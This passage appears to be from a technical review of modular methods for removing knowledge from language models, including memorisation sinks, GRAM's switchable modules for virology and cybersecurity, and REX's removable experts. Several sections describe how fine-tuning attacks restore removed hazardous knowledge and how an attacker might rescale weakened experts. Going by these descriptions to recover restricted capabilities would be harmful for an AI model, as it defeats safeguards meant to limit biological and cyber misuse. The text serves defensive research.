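The shared neurons therefore learn from every document, and nothing explicitly prevents them from memorising it. Where the memory ends up depends on how quickly each group of neurons forgets. Grammar helps with nearly all documents, so training keeps reinforcing it in the shared neurons. The exact wording of one story helps with no other story, so each update from another document weakens it slightly in the shared neurons. The sinks lose less of it because they are switched off for most other documents.

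In simplified form, the analysis of Ghosal and colleagues compares two quantities:

- memory in the shared neurons = k · a − (N − k) · e
- memory in the document's sinks = k · a − p · (N − k) · e

Here k is how often the model sees the document, N is the total number of training steps, a is the amount one reading adds, e is the amount one other document removes, and p is the share of sinks that each document uses.

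Suppose a document appears in 10 of 400 steps. Each appearance adds 1 unit, and each of the other 390 steps removes 0.02 units from the neurons it updates. Those steps all update the shared neurons, which end with 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 units. With p = 0.3, only about 30% of them update a given sink neuron, so the sinks end with 10 − 2.34, or about 7.7 units. With p = 0.7, the sinks would end with only about 4.5 units, and the separation broke down at that setting in the experiments.

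The sinks also leave the shared neurons less to learn, much as in absorption. When one story appeared in training every 40 steps, the model's loss on that story fluctuated less with sinks than in ordinary training.

### What ablating the sinks removed

The model with sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, even with the sinks ablated, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's loss was close to zero, while the ablated model's loss was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Ablating the sinks therefore removed much, but not all, of the memorised text.

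Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on up to 2 billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, but it also included 5,000 children's stories that were each repeated. Ablating the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Performance on new stories stayed close to that of ordinarily trained models.

The method needs a document to have the same ID each time it appears. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong ID, but much less well at 50%. Copies of a document on the web often differ slightly, and the larger models computed each ID from the document's tokens, so a copy with one changed word would get different sinks. The paper leaves tests of adversarial extraction to future work and does not test relearning.

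These experiments always ablated all the sinks at once, which removes memorised text in general instead of one chosen document. In the 344-million-parameter model, each layer has about 1,229 sinks and each document uses about 369 of them. Two documents would share about 111 sinks on average, so ablating one document's sinks would also remove an average of about 30% of the sinks used by any other document.

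### Sinks for six million Wikipedia articles

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made the sets much sparser. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. The model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of the sinks. A developer can remove only a whole article, with all the facts that only it contains, although Roland and colleagues describe this as isolating individual facts.

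A user's prompt doesn't come with an article's ID, so the model has to choose the sinks itself. It compares the prompt with a stored vector for each article and activates the sinks of the most similar article. To unlearn an article, the developer disables its sinks, which takes no further training. Prompts about that article then activate the sinks of the next most similar one.

The researchers used fill-in-the-blank questions to compare the result with a model retrained without the article. Disabling the sinks removed the same facts that retraining removed, but left those that the retrained model could still produce because related articles state them or make them easy to infer. Across four general benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

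More sinks per article let the model remember more. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising the number from 50 to 250 increased the truth ratio, a score for how well the model knows an article's own facts, from about 1 to 5.8. The pool of sinks grew in proportion, so the overlap between articles stayed the same. The truth ratio after disabling the sinks showed no consistent change. A smaller pool, with more overlap, reduced what the model remembered and made slightly more of each article end up in the shared neurons.

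### The Harry Potter test

For the recovery tests, Ghosal and colleagues assigned sinks to units larger than an article. They trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, treated the books as one more cluster, and gave each cluster its own sinks. They compared this model with one trained on the web text alone.

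With the Harry Potter sinks disabled, the model matched the reference model on book text and on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. Given the first words of the first book, it wrote about a city council instead of Hogwarts. An automated search for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages worked no better than on the reference model.

The relearning test measured the models' loss on some passages after fine-tuning on other text from the books. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO lost the effect of unlearning within 10 steps. The model with disabled sinks relearned the books about as fast as the reference model, which had never seen them, learned them.

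Unlike the facts in Deeb and Roger's test, passages from the same novels help to predict one another, but the reference has the same advantage, so comparing against it largely corrects for this. The comparison is the best evidence so far that this kind of separation removes knowledge from the parameters still in use. However, it covers only one set of books, and the paper has no relearning test for a single Wikipedia article.

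The switched-off sinks stayed in the model, so anyone who has the weights and knows which sinks belong to the books could turn them on again. A developer who wants to release the weights would have to permanently set those neurons to zero, which the researchers did not test.

### How often two articles share sinks

Overlap determines what permanent deletion would cost. Suppose the model chooses each article's 100 sinks at random from the 8,000. For any one sink of article A, the chance that article B also uses it is 100/8,000, or 1.25%. On average, the two articles therefore share

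100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks.

The chance that they share no sinks is (7,900/8,000) × (7,899/7,999) × … , a product of 100 factors that equals about 28%. They share exactly one sink 36% of the time, two 23% of the time, and three or more 13% of the time.

In 72% of article pairs, the two articles share sinks, but usually only one or two of their hundred. This small overlap is why disabling an article's sinks works so well for one article at a time. When a prompt about a deleted article goes to another article's sinks, only about one of the deleted article's hundred sinks is likely to be active. Although every document updates the shared neurons, only 1.25% of the other articles update any given sink.

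With 6 million articles, however, 1.25% is 75,000. Setting one article's sinks to zero would remove at least one sink from about 4.3 million others. A single deletion would probably do little harm, but the losses add up because each request zeroes another random 1.25% of the pool:

| Articles permanently deleted | Average share of another article's sinks lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
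| 55 | 50% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 370 | 99% |

A few hundred deletions would erase nearly all of the model's article-specific memory. To keep articles from sharing any sinks, the model would have to either cover only 80 articles or have 600 million sinks. If each sink had an input vector and an output vector of 2,048 numbers each, 600 million sinks would require about 2.5 trillion parameters in every layer.

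Using fewer sinks per article reduces overlap, since the average overlap between two articles grows with the square of the number of sinks each one uses. With 50 sinks per article and the same pool, only 27% of article pairs would share any, but each article would have less room for its own facts.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can avoid the problem by disabling combinations of sink neurons instead of erasing the neurons. It keeps a list of deleted articles and never activates their combinations, so the individual neurons remain available for other articles. But traces of the deleted articles stay in the weights, as they do when Monet masks an expert whose two halves other experts still use.

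### Giving each group of documents its own block

Overlap disappears if the developer settles for fewer, larger units. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes clustered gradient routing, which works in four steps:

1. Sort the training data into groups by meaning, without any labels.
2. Split the model's parameters into blocks that do not overlap.
3. Train a small router to decide which block receives the main gradient update from each group. All blocks stay active when the model makes a prediction.
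4. To unlearn a document, freeze the router and apply an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds the document's group.

On TOFU and MUSE, the two unlearning benchmarks described earlier, the model stayed more useful after unlearning than it did with existing methods. The amount it forgot and the privacy risk for the forgotten data were similar.

The removable unit is less clear here than with sinks. Each block holds a group of documents, so deleting a block to remove one document would remove the whole group. The model is also never trained with a block missing, so ablating one would probably cause the same damage that Ghosal and colleagues found with plain gradient masking. The block therefore only shows where to apply an ordinary unlearning method, as SEUF's selected expert does, and later fine-tuning could undo the result in the same way. The unlearning method would still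 have to separate the document from the others in the block.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even perfect deletion of a document may leave its facts deducible from other facts the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if the remaining facts, together with a given set of logical rules, no longer imply it, and treats the unlearning as superficial otherwise.

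Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Maria is Leo's mother from a model that also stores the facts that Paul is Leo's father and that Maria is Paul's wife. The deleted fact still follows from these two by the rule that a father's wife is the mother, so the developer must also delete one of them. If the model also stores the facts that Eva is Leo's full sister and that Maria is Eva's mother, the deleted fact follows from those as well, and the developer must delete one of them too. Removing the original fact then requires deleting two others, which may both be harmless and useful.

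Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for such routes among the facts a model has learned. They extract a graph of related facts from text, keep those to which the model assigns enough confidence, and select supporting facts to unlearn along with the target. This made the forgetting much more thorough than unlearning the target alone, while preserving the model's general usefulness.

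By this standard, the Wikipedia model fails on the facts it was designed to keep. When the researchers disable an article, they want the model to keep anything that follows from other articles, because a model retrained without that article would know it too. That is reasonable for a copyright claim, which concerns one source, but it isn't enough for someone who wants a model to forget a private fact, or for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous method that can be pieced together from several papers.

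Disabling every article that states or supports the fact would remove it only if it is stored in those articles' sinks. A fact that many articles repeat is reinforced as often as a rule of grammar, so it may well be stored in the shared neurons, which the model can't do without. The published results don't show where such facts are stored, because disabling one article activates the sinks of the most similar remaining one, and the surviving facts could come from those sinks. Disabling all the relevant articles together, and comparing the result with a model retrained without any of them, would show whether the facts had been in the sinks.

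## One model with several removable modules

A developer may need to withhold different sets of subjects from different users. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might need a model with advanced knowledge of virology but little knowledge of how to break into computer networks, while a security company might need the reverse. Four sensitive subjects make 16 combinations, and a developer using data filtering would have to pretrain a separate model for each. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce all 16 models in a single training run. GRAM has a separate removable module for each subject, whereas SGTM has a single reserved region.

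### DEMix and its experts for each kind of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) had already built a language model with one removable part per subject. They replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it, so there was no router to train. Training on any document still updated the attention layers and the embeddings.

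To test removal, they switched off one expert at a time in their smallest model and measured perplexity on the matching text. For comparison, they retrained the model with old books in place of that source.

| Text | All experts on | Matching expert off | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
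| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off the expert raised perplexity 83% as much as retraining did. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of what the model learned about a source was in that source's expert. But they warned that the shared attention layers and embeddings may also hold some of it, so switching off the expert does not guarantee forgetting. They did not test whether fine-tuning the model afterwards would bring the knowledge back.

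DEMix has no feed-forward layer that all texts share, so each expert has to learn grammar and general knowledge from its own source. This is feasible when every source is large. The smallest of DEMix's eight sources had 700 million tokens, but a sensitive subject may have far less text.

### A shared core with small modules

GRAM keeps an ordinary feed-forward layer as a core and places smaller modules beside it. The output of each layer is

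h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in), summed over the modules i = 2 to N

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, a model with about 800 million parameters, the core has 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules has 640. Each module adds 49 million parameters across the whole network. There is no learned router. Labels set the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

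Training uses one rule for text on a sensitive subject and another for general text. The core includes the attention layers and embeddings.

| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject (auxiliary batch) | Core and the matching module | The module always, the core with probability p_as |
| General text (core batch) | Core, joined with probability p_cr by one random module | All the parts that made the prediction |

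A third setting, p_af, controls how often training draws text on each sensitive subject.

Labelled text on a sensitive subject can therefore update the core, unlike in SGTM. In the main experiment p_as was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen on such text. This is strictly true only if p_as is 0.

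The modules also learn from general text. This is meant to train the core and the modules to work together, so that switching a module on does not disturb the model's predictions on text outside that module's subject. With p_cr at 0.2 and 16 billion tokens of general text, each of the four modules helped to process roughly 800 million of those tokens. Each subject had 40 million tokens of its own, and training sampled these three or four times as often as their share of the data would dictate. A module therefore processed at least five times as much general text as text on its own subject.

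### The compute ratio

A rise of 0.2 in the loss may mean a lot for one subject and little for another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio. The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. They record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fit a curve,

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted separately for each subject. Solving the formula for s gives the step at which the baseline reaches any given loss. Then

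compute ratio = (step at which the baseline reaches the model's loss) / (step at which it reaches its own final loss).

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 3.25 at step 6,000 and 3.01 at the end. If a GRAM model without its virology module also has a virology loss of 3.25, its compute ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. On subjects the model should keep, the ratio should be close to 1. It can exceed 1 if the model does better than the baseline.

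A lower ratio is better for removed subjects, but zero is not a realistic target because general text teaches a model English, the style of scientific papers and some basic biology, all of which help it predict virology papers it has never seen. A filtered model's ratio shows how much of the score comes from this general learning. These ratios can't be compared directly with the compute penalties that Shilov and colleagues reported for SGTM, because the two measures use different reference curves.

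### Switching story topics on and off

The first test used Simple Stories, a collection of about two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order, among them "Alien Encounters" and "A Deadline or Time Limit", and treated the rest as general text. They compared their 26-million-parameter model with five filtered models, one trained only on the general stories and four trained with one extra topic each.

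The table also includes LoRA adapters, DEMix and MaxEnt. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The last column gives results after fine-tuning each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic, about 33,000 tokens per topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
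|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scored within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. But the stories are so alike that even a filtered model scored 0.78 on topics left out of its training data, so the scores can't show much forgetting. The difference is easier to see in the models' writing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

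DEMix scored poorly on everything, so its low score on removed topics doesn't show that removal worked. Roland and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the lack of a shared core, which meant that each expert had to learn the basics of the language from its own topic. This explanation fits DEMix's score of 0.18 on kept topics better than its 0.25 on general stories, because the expert for general stories was trained on most of the text. The equal size of the experts, which the paper also criticises, may also have contributed.

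The same stories show what the two probabilities do. Letting the topics' text update the core more often improved the model but weakened the separation:

| Compute ratio | Core never learns from topic batches (p_as = 0) | Core always learns from them (p_as = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

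When modules never took part in general batches (p_cr = 0), the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 either way. When a module always took part (p_cr = 1), the core came to depend on one, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with every module off.

Adding more modules did little harm. Roland and colleagues increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while holding those topics at a combined 20% of the text. The ratio stayed near 0.88 on general stories and 0.9 on kept topics. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 on removed topics, rising modestly as each topic's share of the text shrank.

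### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For the 800-million-parameter model, the general text consisted of educational web pages, computer code and a sample of scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language used as a substitute for a company's private code. Each of these subjects made up 0.25% of the training text. The general and sensitive papers were processed the same way, so a model could not score well on virology merely by learning how converted papers are laid out.

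GRAM came close to the five filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With its virology module on, it reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM used no more computation than the baseline because it trained on slightly less text to offset its extra neurons.

A module can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's ability in the module's subject rose steadily with the number, and its performance on general text stayed level.

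In a test on one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, ablation raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "viral" and "fission", and hardly at all on ordinary ones. This is a sign of selective forgetting, but it does not distinguish removal from suppression, because MaxEnt produced the same pattern and its forgetting was easy to reverse.

### What half a million tokens can show

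To test for suppression, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from every removed subject. This came to about 0.5 million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of the baseline's training text on that subject. They allowed the attacker up to 200 passes through the passages and scored each model at the point where it best predicted unseen text on the subject.

This attack reversed most of MaxEnt's forgetting. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, which is good evidence that ablation did not leave knowledge in the core that a little training could reactivate. The core might have kept such knowledge, since it had learned from half of the auxiliary batches.

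This result is much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the attack used only about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million, almost 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. A larger attack might therefore defeat both GRAM and filtering, or it might reveal a difference between them that this one was too small to show. Roland and colleagues also did not run Deeb and Roger's version of the test.

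### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained GRAM at seven sizes, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The text on the sensitive subjects always totaled 1% of the amount of general text. At each size, they compared only one configuration, which kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

GRAM's results on the removed subjects stayed close to those of filtering at every model size, and for both methods the ratio on those subjects fell as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for filtering medical text. This is probably because a small model spends most of its training on basic language, which it can learn from any text. A large baseline also learns details of cybersecurity or nuclear physics that general text does not contain, so a model trained without text on those subjects falls further behind.

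The trend is measured against a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that the larger ablated models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. For misuse, this absolute ability matters more than how far the model falls short of an unrestricted one.

Larger models were also harder to attack, but this is partly due to the test's design. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 22% of the baseline's training text on that subject at the smallest model size and about 0.2% at the largest. The trend might have been flatter if the attacker's data had grown with the model.

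At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the smaller models' results would suggest, and the paper treats this as an anomaly. The likely cause is a change in the training procedure. When a full batch doesn't fit in memory, developers split it into smaller ones and add up their gradients before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in an update had to follow the same rule, for example the one for virology. This weakened learning on the kept subjects, so the team drew the sensitive text three or four times as often to compensate. For the largest model, they let one update combine different kinds of batches, which solved the problem, but they kept the extra sampling.

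A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without extra sampling, the new procedure raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. The 5-billion-parameter model is therefore stronger evidence that GRAM removes knowledge at that size than that it preserves other knowledge as well as filtering does. Each of the two largest sizes was also run only once.

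### Adapters as removable modules

A simpler approach is to pretrain one model on filtered text, freeze it, and train a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. Removing an adapter leaves exactly the filtered model, which has learned nothing from texts on that subject if they were labeled correctly. GRAM doesn't guarantee this, because sensitive text also updates its core.

Roland and colleagues gave the adapters the same number of parameters as GRAM's modules and included some general text in their training. At 800 million parameters, the adapters matched GRAM on general text, on kept and removed subjects, and in the recovery test. Their results also stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues note that their test conditions suit LoRA, which may not have enough capacity for a subject with much more text.

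The form of the removable part seems to matter little. In tests at 100 million parameters, GRAM worked about as well with LoRA matrices as with added neurons, and the same was true of modules trained after pretraining. The differences in results came from when and how the part was trained.

GRAM predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas LoRA got worse on every subject when all four adapters were on. Only GRAM therefore worked well across combinations of subjects, though the published comparison covers just virology alone and all four subjects together. Neither method was trained with all four parts on, and Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM performs better.

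The methods differed more when labels were missing. In the tests on models with 400 million parameters, a random half of the training text had its labels removed. Filtering and LoRA treated this half as general text, while GRAM switched on every module and trained all the parameters on it.

| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
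| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

LoRA fails here for the same reason as filtering. Its frozen base model was trained on half of the sensitive text, and removing an adapter cannot undo that. GRAM's advantage probably comes from absorption, the effect that lets SGTM tolerate missing labels, although the paper did not test this directly.

GRAM needed a different design to achieve this result, with a slightly smaller core and modules only an eighth of their usual size relative to the baseline's layers. Roland and colleagues tested only the configuration with every module off, so it is unclear how well such small modules would work for a user who is allowed to access virology knowledge. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary.

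Developers have built much larger models from separately trained parts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from a public model with 7 billion parameters and trained one extra expert for each of seven collections, such as news or academic papers, while everything else stayed frozen. They then joined the experts into an MoE model with 37 billion parameters. The owner of a collection can train an expert without handing over the data and later withdraw the data by removing the expert.

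When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. But even without a news expert, the public model scored 76.0 on the news test, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Removing an expert takes away what the model learned from that expert's collection, and in this case the model had learned most of the skill from public text.

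### Different versions for different users

Roland and colleagues propose access control as the main use. Trusted users get the full model, and others get one with some modules off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to organise this. In one, users who pass a review reach the more capable version through a separate, secured connection. In the other, everyone uses the full model, and the system checks a user's permission when it detects a request for a restricted capability.

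Wybitul (2025) explains in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* why the user's identity matters. A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm might ask, in the same words, which viral proteins antibodies recognise. He proposes sorting knowledge into categories and asking users for stronger proof as the risk rises, from an identity check to a biosafety certificate. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

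Wybitul considered separate models too expensive and suggested removable modules, which were then only theoretical. In his version, the model switches on the virology module when needed, which triggers the check on the user. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would avoid the check but also lose the module's knowledge. In GRAM, nothing in the model chooses the modules, so it cannot trigger such a check. The server would have to set them from the user's permissions before the model runs.

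Such a system would link people's identities to what they ask, and it could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates. The full weights also remain on the server, so anyone who stole them would get every module. A developer who publishes the weights can avoid this by deleting the sensitive modules first. Because GRAM's modules share no neurons, deleting one leaves the others intact, unlike the memorisation sinks of Ghosal and colleagues.

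Like a filtered model, an ablated one can still use information in the prompt. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models could work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that a company can monitor what users put into the prompt, and that supplying large amounts of virology at least takes effort. Neither point helps much once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested, including filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the relevant passage.

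O'Brien and colleagues propose another form of access control that relies on the same ability. They would keep sensitive documents in a database that a filtered model can search only when it works for a trusted user. This would need no modules, but the model would have to understand advanced virology from the retrieved documents alone.

### Obstacles to practical use

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from harmless knowledge. Making vaccines and biological weapons draws on much of the same virology, and a single virology module contains the knowledge for both. A user without clearance would lose the harmless part along with the dangerous part. Finer categories would help, but each would need its own module and enough labelled text to train it.

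GRAM's published scores all measure how well the models predict text, not whether an ablated model can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also tested the models straight after pretraining, before the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That training could weaken the separation, for example if conversations about viruses updated the core. A related result from filtering is somewhat encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although those models had no modules to keep separate.

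GRAM would also complicate the training of a commercial model. Combining batches is one difficulty, and developers would also have to choose the subjects and label the text before pretraining begins. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

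## Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts of a finished model

GRAM and SGTM require developers to choose the sensitive subjects before pretraining. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX adds new experts, trains the model to use them for hazardous text, and then deletes them. A developer can publish the model without the new experts and keep a full version for vetted users only.

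In a finished model, the original experts already hold the hazardous knowledge. If it stays there, deleting the new experts won't remove it from the model. REX therefore has to weaken the knowledge in the original experts as well as add new experts to hold it.

### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses

For hazardous text, Jin and colleagues used the biology or cybersecurity documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. For general text, they used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They ran both through the original model and recorded how often the router chose each expert. An expert's score is

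Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that use expert i. REX selects the eight experts with the highest scores in each layer.

Suppose the router chooses expert A for 30% of hazardous tokens and 29% of general tokens, and expert B for 12% and 2%. Expert A handles more hazardous text, but it is a general-purpose expert and scores only 1 point. Expert B scores 10 points, so REX ranks it higher. SEUF ranks experts only by their use on the forget set, so it would tend to rank A higher.

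REX copies each selected expert, together with its row in the router matrix, and adds a little random noise to the copy. It then scales down the source expert by a factor s, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the experiments. Left at full strength, the source experts would compete with their copies for hazardous text, and training would need much more data. Scaling them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

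REX adds eight experts to each layer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 each have 40 layers of 256 experts, so each model gains 320. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers of 128 experts, so it gains 240. The router still chooses eight experts per token in all three models.

### Training the two groups on different text

The next stage freezes the attention layers, the embeddings and the shared experts that process every token. It trains only the routers and the other experts, under two rules:

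| Training text | Experts that the router can choose | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | New experts and routers |
| General | Original experts only | Original experts and routers |

REX uses SGTM's masking rule to decide which parameters learn from which text. For general text, it also sets the new experts' scores to −∞ before the router chooses, so the model learns to process such text without them. Hazardous text never trains the original experts, and Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge already in them to fade through catastrophic forgetting as they learn from other text.

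The −∞ rule applies only during this stage. Afterwards the router can again choose any expert, so it has to learn to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. Two extra losses train it to do this. The mass loss uses z̄, the average share of the gate weight that goes to the new experts:

- on hazardous text: λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z̄)
- on general text: λ_s · max(0, z̄ − τ_s)

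For Qwen3.5, the floor τ_h was 0.75 with weight 6, and the ceiling τ_s was 0.02 with weight 1. If the new experts receive 60% of the gate weight on hazardous text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it is zero if they receive 75% or more.

Even with a very small gate weight, a new expert can take one of the eight places from an original expert. The rank loss discourages this on general text:

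L_rank = average of max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max))

Here h_max is the highest score of any new expert, s_K is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, and δ is a safety margin of 0.1. If s_K is 2.00 and h_max is 1.95, the new expert is below the cut-off but too close to it, so the loss is 0.05. If h_max falls to 1.85, the loss is zero. The full objective is

L = L_LM + L_mass + λᵣ · L_rank

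where L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss and λᵣ is 30.

Training redirected much of the hazardous text to the new experts. On biology, their share of the gate weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%, depending on the model. On cybersecurity, it rose from 15–22% to only 35–47%, probably because the smaller document collection allowed just 7 million tokens of hazardous training text, compared with about 160 million for biology. The separation was also imperfect on general text, where the new experts in the Intern-S2 biology model received 20% of the gate weight, ten times the intended ceiling.

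The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of zero for the new experts in four of the six experiments (Qwen3.5 on biology and all three models on cybersecurity). Hazardous text therefore trained only the routers, and the new experts remained slightly noisy copies of the source experts. In these experiments, REX copied the knowledge instead of moving it, directed hazardous text to the copies and weakened the originals. Deleting a copy can't remove anything that the original still holds, so the result depends on how much the originals had lost.

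### What deletion removed and what RMU removed

REX next removes the new experts and their router rows, and applies RMU to what remains. This cleanup changes only expert networks in three early layers (layers 7 to 9 in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2). The developer can then reattach the removed experts to make the full version. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores about 25%. The column for RMU alone gives the accuracy after the same cleanup is applied to the original model.

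| Model and subject | Original | Deletion | Deletion and RMU | RMU alone | New experts reattached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% | 80.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 30.9% | 52.8% |
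| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 38.9% |

In Qwen3.5, relocation and deletion lowered the biology score by 20.3 points, and RMU lowered it by another 30.5. After the deletion, the model still had about 65% of its original above-chance accuracy. Gemma 4 kept 84% of its above-chance accuracy on biology and 90% on cybersecurity, so deletion had little effect on it. Most of the final reduction in every biology test therefore came from RMU, and fine-tuning usually reverses RMU's effects.

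RMU alone would have lowered Qwen3.5's score to 41.6%, so relocation and deletion lowered it by only another 9.2 points. The final scores also overstate how much knowledge the models lost. Qwen3.5's 32.4% is below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues' strategy of choosing the longest answer scores on the biology questions. RMU probably disrupts how the model processes the questions as well as its recall.

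Jin and colleagues also tested the parts of the relocation stage on Intern-S2, measuring biology accuracy after deletion but before RMU:

| Version | Biology accuracy after deletion | Fall caused by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3% | 15.1 points |
| Without the −∞ rule for general text | 65.9% | 14.8 points |
| Without the routing losses | 70.2% | 13.8 points |
| Gradient masking only | 68.4% | 15.8 points |

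The full method left the least knowledge behind, but it beat plain gradient masking by only about four points, with one run of each. Deletion itself removed slightly more knowledge with plain gradient masking. The full method still ended with a lower score because its relocation training had already reduced the model's score before anything was deleted.

All four versions started from the same expanded model with weakened source experts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weakening contributed. Its contribution matters for security because someone who worked out which experts REX had scaled down could try scaling them up again. This might not fully restore the experts, since later training changes them too, but the attack would take little effort to test.

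### What was lost elsewhere

Removing biology knowledge lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. The paper's abstract describes a change of less than 3 points, but that figure compares the reduced model with the version that has its new experts reattached, which scored 80.1%. Intern-S2 lost 4.0 points and Gemma 4 lost 5.6. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered the three models' scores by between 0.9 and 2.4 points.

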